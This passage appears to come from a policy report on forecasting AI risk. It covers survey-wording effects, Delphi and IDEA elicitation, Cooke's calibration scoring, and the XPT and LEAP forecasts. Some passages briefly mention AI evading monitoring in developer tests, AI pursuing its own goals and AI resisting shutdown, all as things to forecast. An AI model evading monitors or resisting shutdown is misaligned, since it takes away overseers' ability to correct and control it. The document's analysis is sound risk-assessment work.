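The format of the question also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents estimated the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, answers in the first format implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and answers in the second implied 34 years. The headline date of 2047 combines the two, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

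Two groups of experts gave inconsistent answers about the risk of extinction. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the average answer was 16.2 per cent. They asked another group for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this, and the average was 19.4 per cent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. The difference is larger than chance would normally produce between groups of this size. The second question probably drew higher estimates because it supplied a mechanism, and people find an event easier to believe in once they can picture how it would happen.

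Members of the public can be far more inconsistent. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events for comparison. AI researchers may be somewhat less affected by the wording because they are more used to numbers.

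Surveys also define their milestones differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey whose milestone was AI that does more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Müller and Bostrom's milestone required only that AI do "most human professions" at the level of a typical human. Even specialists confuse these definitions. The AI Impacts milestone requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it in Müller and Bostrom's words, which set a much lower standard.

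Answers to a well-worded question can still be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP, asked its members what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The average answer was 23 per cent, and the institute at first presented this as the probability of the scenario. The two numbers can be very different, because an expert who is sure that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute corrected its report after readers objected.

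The newest survey results need similar care. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In the AI Impacts survey three years earlier, 35 per cent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 per cent preferred faster progress. Researchers may well have become more worried, but favouring a slowdown is not quite the same as feeling optimistic about one. The new figure also combines slowing with stopping, which Congress would vote on separately, so legislators voting on the Sanders and Casar ban need the figure for stopping alone.

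A good question leaves no room for argument about its meaning. One common test is whether somebody with perfect knowledge of the future could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will developers build superintelligence by 2035?" fails this test. A better version would be "By 31 December 2035, will a single AI system complete at least 90 of these 100 listed tasks, without human help, to a standard that a majority of the named judges rate above that of the best human specialist?" This wording is clumsy and leaves out much of what people mean by superintelligence, but it ensures that all the experts answer the same question.

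The assessor should then ask about the danger separately, as a conditional forecast (a probability that assumes some other stated event happens). The question might be how likely AI is to kill at least a tenth of humanity in the following ten years if such a system exists by 2035. It is also worth splitting the panel randomly in half and giving each half a different wording. If the answers differ widely, the report should print both sets.

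### Training, private estimates and discussion

Most experts have never had to state a probability that somebody later checked. Training usually starts with practice questions that have known answers. When experts give ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the right number, about one number in ten should fall outside its range, but for beginners the share is often far higher. Experts also need practice with small probabilities, because many people treat 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent as much the same. Showing them the odds of some familiar rare events could teach the difference, but Karger's results suggest that it would also lower their estimates. An assessor who uses such examples should say so and print them.

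Panellists have to give their estimates privately before any discussion, or they may just follow the most senior member. Discussion can then bring out facts and arguments that some members had missed, and reveal disagreements that come only from different definitions. Suppose four panellists put the chance of catastrophe between 0.1 and 5 per cent and the fifth puts it at 40 per cent. If the fifth was counting any accident that killed a million people, while the rest were thinking of extinction, most of the gap may disappear once they all use the same definition. But if the fifth lowers the estimate only because it is uncomfortable to be the odd one out, the panel has lost information. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the report includes both rounds of estimates and the reasons for each change.

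The oldest formal method for eliciting expert judgements is Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Panellists do not meet. A coordinator circulates their estimates and reasons anonymously, and they revise their answers over several rounds. In an early trial, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American munitions output by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at the start and from 167 to 360 at the end. Nobody knew the true number, so the narrower range doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

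Mark Burgman, Victoria Hemming and colleagues developed a variant called the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for its four steps.

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a private estimate. For a quantity, this consists of the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes.
2. Discuss. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the group talks about why they differ. The group does not have to agree.
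3. Estimate. Each expert gives a second estimate, again in private.
4. Aggregate. The assessor combines the second estimates by a stated rule.

Experts choose their own level of confidence in the first step, so the facilitator has to put their ranges on a common scale. Suppose the facilitator asks an expert how many of the 100 tasks the best system will complete in 2030. The expert gives a low of 60, a high of 90 and a best guess of 80, and is 60 per cent confident that the true number lies in that range. To turn this into a 90 per cent range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The new range runs from 80 − 30 = 50 to 80 + 15 = 95. The expert can then object to the wider range.

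Unlike the classic Delphi method, IDEA lets participants talk to each other directly. This makes misunderstandings easier to clear up but gives confident speakers more influence. Murray and colleagues use IDEA to obtain the inputs for their AI risk models.

The recorded reasons should include a date and, ideally, what would change the expert's mind, because opinions about AI can become outdated within weeks. In August 2026 the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. By 10 November, after METR had published its assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that the whole team thought this was likely to happen in 2027. A panel that finished its work in September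 would have missed this change.

### Scoring experts with Cooke's classical model

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, set out his classical model, a way to find out which experts deserve more trust, which Delphi and IDEA do not in themselves reveal. Alongside the questions that matter, the assessor asks seed questions, whose answers the assessor knows or will soon know but the experts do not.

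For every seed question the expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance that it is below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance that it is below the highest. These numbers create four intervals, and for a well-calibrated expert the true answers should fall into them in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The assessor counts the actual proportions, s, and measures how far they are from p:

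I = Σ s·ln(s/p)

The sum runs over the four intervals, ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty interval adds zero to the sum. If the proportions match exactly, I is zero. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions and the true values fall as follows.

| Interval | Expected share, p | True answers | Actual share, s | s·ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
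| From the 5% to the 50% value | 0.45 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| From the 50% to the 95% value | 0.45 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.538 |

The last column adds up to I ≈ 0.751. Even a perfectly calibrated expert would rarely match p exactly on ten questions, so the assessor has to allow for luck. If an expert is well calibrated and the number of questions N is large enough, 2N·I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here 2N·I = 20 × 0.751 ≈ 15.0. The calibration score is the probability that a value from this distribution exceeds 15.0, which is about 0.002, so a well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about twice in a thousand attempts.

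This expert was overconfident, because six of the ten answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only one should have. Another expert whose answers were split 1, 4, 4 and 1 would have a statistic of about 0.9 and a score of about 0.83.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are. The model multiplies the two scores to weight each expert's contribution to the combined answer, and can assign zero weight to experts whose calibration is too poor. Ten seed questions are few for the chi-squared approximation, and a small difference between two experts' scores may mean nothing. But unlike seniority or publication count, the score is based on performance.

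### Asking specialists about ice sheets

Climate scientists used this method on a problem that has something in common with superintelligence. Computer models are poor at predicting how fast the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets could collapse, and nobody has watched it happen. For "Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment" (2019), Jonathan Bamber and colleagues therefore asked 22 specialists, at workshops in the United States and Britain, how much the ice sheets would add to sea level. The specialists gave 5, 50 and 95 per cent values for two levels of warming, and Bamber and colleagues used seed questions to weight each person's answers.

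| Warming by 2100 | Median addition to sea level by 2100 | 95% value |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

When the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers were included, the 95 per cent value for sea level rise under the higher level of warming was above two metres. Bamber and colleagues concluded that coastal planners should consider rises of that size. This was useful to planners whether or not the specialists agreed, because someone designing a flood barrier cares more about the 95 per cent value than the median, and an average of best guesses would not have shown it.

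The panel also estimated how the processes in different ice sheets depended on each other, because warm conditions that speed up ice loss in Greenland may do the same in Antarctica. Accounting for this dependence raised the results by roughly 15 per cent. Bamber and colleagues also found that experts' uncertainty had grown since 2013, despite better models and more data, so an assessor should not assume that more research will make a panel more confident.

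No one can check the figures for 2100 yet, so this elicitation also depends on short-term performance being a guide to long-term performance. That is easier to believe for ice than for AI, because the physics of ice will be the same in 2100, satellites measure the losses every year, and specialists share a theory about what drives them. Experts on superintelligence do not agree on such a theory, and future systems may work differently from present ones.

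### The Delphi study of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent elicitation on AI risks. The team recruited 272 people from 37 countries through direct invitations, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. Nine panel members worked for leading AI companies.

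The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Panellists considered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI pursuing goals of its own, but rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each one they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. In later rounds they saw how everyone else had answered, with anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings.

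Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophic outcome of at least 10 per cent. The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With pragmatic efforts, the panel's average fell to 12 per cent for that risk and by 8 points to 9 per cent for AI pursuing its own goals. All 24 risks stayed at or above 5 per cent.

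The survey defined "catastrophic" broadly, as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or equally serious damage to, for example, democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold in 2005. The 21.5 per cent figure is therefore not the chance of human extinction, and it is not comparable with estimates of extinction from other surveys. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, for catastrophes with a much higher death toll. They also warn against adding up the risks, which overlap and would probably occur together.

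The study is most helpful in showing where the experts still disagreed after three rounds. Each panellist also rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible those groups were for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. The panel reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Better evidence could settle some of those disputes. The disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, for example whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for what its customers' AI does.

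When judging severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Their disagreement was greater for risks with no historical record, including dangerous capabilities, AI pursuing its own goals and the centralisation of power. Those are the risks most relevant to superintelligence. According to the study, the Delphi method exposed these disagreements without resolving them, and this result is useful to an assessor.

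The averages hide how much the experts disagreed, though. If a fifth of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent and everyone else put it at 4 per cent, the average would be about 21 per cent, an estimate nobody gave. The published range of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities measures how precisely the study estimated the average, not how widely the experts differed. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so an assessor could look at the full spread of answers.

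The panellists did not have to prove that they could forecast. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalists would lack the knowledge to compare 24 technical risks, but acknowledge that this may have made the probabilities less well calibrated. Seed questions, whose answers the researchers already know, would have helped to check this if anyone could have written suitable ones.

### What short-term questions can stand in for

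Seed questions are useful only if people who do well on them also tend to do well on the question that matters. That is plausible when the questions are alike. But no seed question is much like a question about superintelligence, because any question with a known answer is about systems that people have so far been able to control.

Experts' performance on seed questions may still partly indicate how reliable their long-range forecasts are. Giving ranges that are too narrow is to some extent a personal habit, and an expert who is very overconfident about next year's AI is unlikely to be well calibrated about 2040. Seed questions can also test knowledge of particular parts of the problem.

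| Possible seed question | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What will the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index be in six months? | Judgement about the pace of progress | Whether any score marks the start of danger |
| How much of a human-designed training improvement will an AI rediscover by itself? | Judgement about AI's ability to do AI research | Whether automated research leads to superintelligence |
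| How often will the next model evade monitoring in its developer's tests? | Judgement about controls on current systems | Whether controls would work on a system that can out-plan its overseers |

Experts disagree most about the entries in the last column. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes this point about METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had accelerated. The finding is evidence that AI is automating AI research. But people who expect superintelligence to take a long time often think the obstacle comes later, for instance in collecting data from fields other than AI research, and METR did not study that step. A forecaster who predicted the acceleration exactly would deserve a high score, but not necessarily more trust on the later step, which Tadepalli considers central to the dispute.

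Mathematics provides a real example. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 per cent. (These are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize.) Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had expected AI to take 27 years to solve such a problem. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The more confident group had given this outcome 2.7 times the probability that the other group had (81/30), so an assessor should trust the confident group somewhat more about how quickly AI will improve. It is much less clear that they know more than the others about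 whether a highly capable AI would resist being switched off.

Scores also cannot distinguish between experts who give the same answers to the seed questions. If the pessimist and the optimist from the earlier example, at 5 and 0.05 per cent, expect the same AI developments over the next two years, they will get the same score however many short-term questions the assessor asks. Before writing the seed questions, the assessor should therefore ask each of them what they expect to see soon that the other does not. If neither can name anything, the dispute is about events too far off for seed questions to help.

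Experts' judgements of small probabilities are also hard to test. Cooke's score checks whether about a tenth of the true answers fall outside an expert's 5 and 95 per cent values. An expert could pass that test and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the chance of one-in-a-thousand events. As with the reactor's accident rate, testing this directly would take many hundreds of trials, and few panels have time for that many questions.

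## How far forecasts of AI risk can be trusted

Scoring experts on short-term questions would help an assessor most if those who scored well also tended to agree about the long-term danger. The Forecasting Research Institute has some data on this from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months forecasting threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, but that record comes from short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics.

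### Four months of argument

The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the participants debated and revised their forecasts again. Participants could win prizes for good written explanations.

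The organisers could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more for coming close. In theory, careful people with the same evidence should reach similar answers, so the best way to predict other people's careful forecasts is to make a careful one. But if most of the group shares a mistake, the method rewards participants for predicting it.

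Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI in a post written with the institute. A "catastrophe" meant AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
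| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In the earlier example, a pause was worth having if the chance of catastrophe was above 0.5 per cent. If catastrophe there means extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster's estimate is just below that threshold and the median AI expert's is well above it, so the pause would be worth having only on the expert's estimate.

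The medians obscure the disagreement within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, a 48-fold range, while the two groups' medians differ only eightfold. At least a quarter of the AI experts, who numbered only about 30, gave lower estimates than the median superforecaster.

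Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because forecasts about distant dates carry less risk of embarrassment. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from a general sense of how dangerous the world is, which arguments about AI are unlikely to change.

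The tournament's format may also help explain why participants didn't come to agree. In a comment on the announcement, one participant said they often waited more than a week for feedback from largely anonymous teammates. Another reader noted that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore doesn't show that such people could never agree. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed.

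Among those who answered a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent and the median expert at 2 per cent. When they were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 1 per cent and 6 per cent. The assumption narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of their disagreement was therefore about what advanced AI would do rather than when it would arrive, so faster progress in AI would do little to settle it.

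### What the first 38 outcomes showed

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group gave with what happened in AI.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
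| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. They had stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters' forecasts for the price of computing power and the cost of the largest training run were soon out of date.

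Specialists expected more progress than generalists in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. These results therefore don't show that specialists should always be trusted over generalists. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster thought $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.6 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

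Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions are a poor test of whether anyone could foresee a sudden break with the past. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but did not clearly beat extending the trend.

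The most important result for an assessor is that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. When the institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the best forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the worst. The results therefore don't support a witness who tells Congress that good forecasters aren't worried about AI, or that the people who saw AI progress coming are the worried ones. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, so a link could still emerge. More outcomes will be known in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

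### The standing panel's forecasts

The tournament is now four years old. For more recent views, an assessor can use LEAP, the institute's standing panel, which has surveyed more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a larger sample of the American public since June 2025. The institute asks new questions in regular waves, so panel members quickly build up a forecasting record.

So far that record also shows people underestimating AI. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14 per cent in 2026 on a benchmark of very hard programming problems, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the problems, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges. (That set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment,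 so the model had solved five.)

In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel answered questions about catastrophe, again defined as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two scenarios for progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

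| Chance of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Legislators can weight these figures by how likely they think each pace of progress is. Someone who thinks the two scenarios equally likely, and ignores anything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at about 6 per cent. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight than the panel might have given it in June.

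The figures don't show that slowing AI down would cut the danger by four-fifths, because the panel's slow scenario covers two different cases. Progress might be slow because the technology had reached its limits, in which case nobody could build a dangerous system. Or Congress might have banned American companies from continuing, while foreign developers could still be working on such a system. Only the second case is relevant to a vote on a ban.

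The institute's summary gives superforecasters' medians only for less extreme events. Superforecasters put the chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 at 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for experts and 35 per cent for the public. They also no longer predict slower progress than experts on every measure of capability. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80 per cent success rate, in 2028, while the median expert predicted 2030. Anyone who cites superforecasters as sceptics about AI should therefore specify which questions they are sceptical about.

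The ninth wave also shows how much the exact terms of a question matter. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count under the panel's rules because the models were already public, although many people would say that the event had happened.

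### How the panel's timelines moved

In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists answered a question repeated from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. These changes are modest, and about three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one point.

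The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives dates for artificial general intelligence, but no earlier answers to compare them with. The experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The panel answered in two parts. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, and 2050 was the median date if that happened. The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), and it does not reach 50 per cent until some years later.

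The 23 per cent figure for rapid progress, which the institute had to correct, was misleading in much the same way. Most readers of a headline never check the question behind it, and a legislator's staff may not have time to.

Leaving out the forecasters' reasons can mislead too. In February 2026 the institute reported that superforecasters expected AI to beat their own benchmark score by 2028, sooner than experts expected, and it called them the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of them had also explained why this would mean little. For example, the benchmark compares AI with superforecasters' results from 2024, and it includes many questions on weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in making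 this point, but the explanations it quotes are in the institute's full report.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is reliable enough to use in policy. A government needs to justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them, they say, and none of the usual ways of justifying a probability works for this risk. They do not object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event, and they call the tournament the best exercise of its kind.

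Forecasters usually estimate risk from past experience. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. For extinction from AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

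A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Forecasters of AI risk have no comparable theory. Some have assumed that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, that doesn't show whether people could control such an AI.

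A government might accept a forecaster's judgement if the forecaster had a good enough record, but records on this subject are not encouraging. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier ones that had failed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record on everyday questions would not show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers.

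They illustrate this with two forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent and so can overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts to give a 95 per cent chance that the better forecaster scores higher under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring probabilities.

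This number is so large mainly because the two are forecasting different events, so luck outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1 per cent, about a thousand questions would be enough. Even that would not test anyone on dangers as rare as one in a million. But with enough resources, this kind of skill could be measured, at least for events with a chance of around one in a few hundred.

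Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published figures are probably too high. One reason is that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Scoring rules can also encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 1 per cent instead of one in a million scores about 0.01 points worse if the event doesn't happen and about 9 points better if it does, so anyone who is unsure has reason to give the higher figure. But this can't explain the tournament's long-range figures, because the organisers scored those reciprocally.

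In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who did use such figures to prefer the superforecasters', because forecasting specialists usually outperform subject specialists. The results published a year later weakened this part of their argument. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters were clearly less accurate on AI.

### Why refusing a number may not help

The most damaging reply is that a government that declines to estimate a probability still has to act, and whatever it does implies an estimate. If it rejects the pause in the earlier example, it is acting as though the chance of catastrophe were below 0.5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so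 hard to estimate.

They answer that whoever wants to limit people's freedom bears the burden of proof. Many legislators will agree, and how far a government may act on speculative risks at all is a separate question. But this principle is about who has to justify themselves, and it provides no evidence that the risk is low. A legislator who votes on that basis should be able to say that the vote rests on the principle.

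Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament before joining the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that words such as "negligible" are also estimates, and that people read them very differently. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10 per cent. The sceptic sees a 1 per cent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the worrier sees an 80 per cent chance. If the attack happened, the worrier's estimate of catastrophe would hardly change, but the sceptic's would rise to one in a thousand.

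In fact it can't rise that far. A 1 per cent chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, gives a combined chance of one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original figure. A sceptic with those beliefs could go no higher than one in 10,000. The error supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the two people had only said "very unlikely" and "more worried than before". An assessor can check whether a witness's numbers are consistent with each other even when there is no outcome to check them against.

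Narayanan and Kapoor accept that near-term forecasts can also be scored against events. They favour forecasting meaningful milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it hardly mattered, because the question defined parity by results in graduate exams.

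Hickman cites the forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example of useful near-term forecasting. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Some published commentary in February still predicted that it would not happen. Hickman picked this one success afterwards, but it shows how officials can get a warning from a changing probability that they would not get from conflicting articles.

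Scoring forecasts is much less helpful for extinction. A comment on the tournament's announcement quotes the finding that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so scores on those indicators will not distinguish the two groups. On this point the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Probabilities of extinction are worth collecting because they expose contradictions and show how much people disagree, but they are too weak to use in a cost-benefit calculation as if they were accident rates.

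### What officials do with a number

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent. Their written report to President Kennedy gave it "a fair chance". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the report's author expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but that Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

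*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received them in words, and more willing to gather further information first. This is evidence against analysts' frequent defense of vague language, that numbers would give decision-makers false confidence.

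This result is harder to apply to a vote on superintelligence. With a proposed military raid, everyone can see which choice is risky. With AI, one side thinks the gamble is to keep building, and the other thinks it is to give up the benefits or let foreign rivals get ahead. Numbers might make legislators more cautious without making them agree on which option is cautious. The greater interest in gathering information applies more easily, since legislators can gather it by commissioning an assessment.

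The same experiments also found that using numbers made the professionals more overconfident when they estimated probabilities, especially those who were worst at the task. Friedman and colleagues suggested that training might correct this. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) supports that suggestion, finding in tests of 1,894 national security officials that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. Training therefore seems quick enough to give to every expert on a panel and to the committee staff who will question them, though it cannot teach them how likely extinction is.

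Precise numbers also carry information that words lose. Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to match common verbal categories such as "likely", and the rounding made the forecasts less accurate. The tournament asked short-term questions of a kind that people have real skill at forecasting. For extinction from AI, the difference between 3 and 4 per cent probably means nothing, but the difference between 3 and 0.03 per cent still matters.

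People can still misunderstand each other when they give probabilities. Lina Khan, when chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described her view of AI as optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word "optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. A report can reduce this problem by stating what each probability would imply for a decision, such as whether it is high enough to make a pause worthwhile.

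### Questioning a quoted forecast

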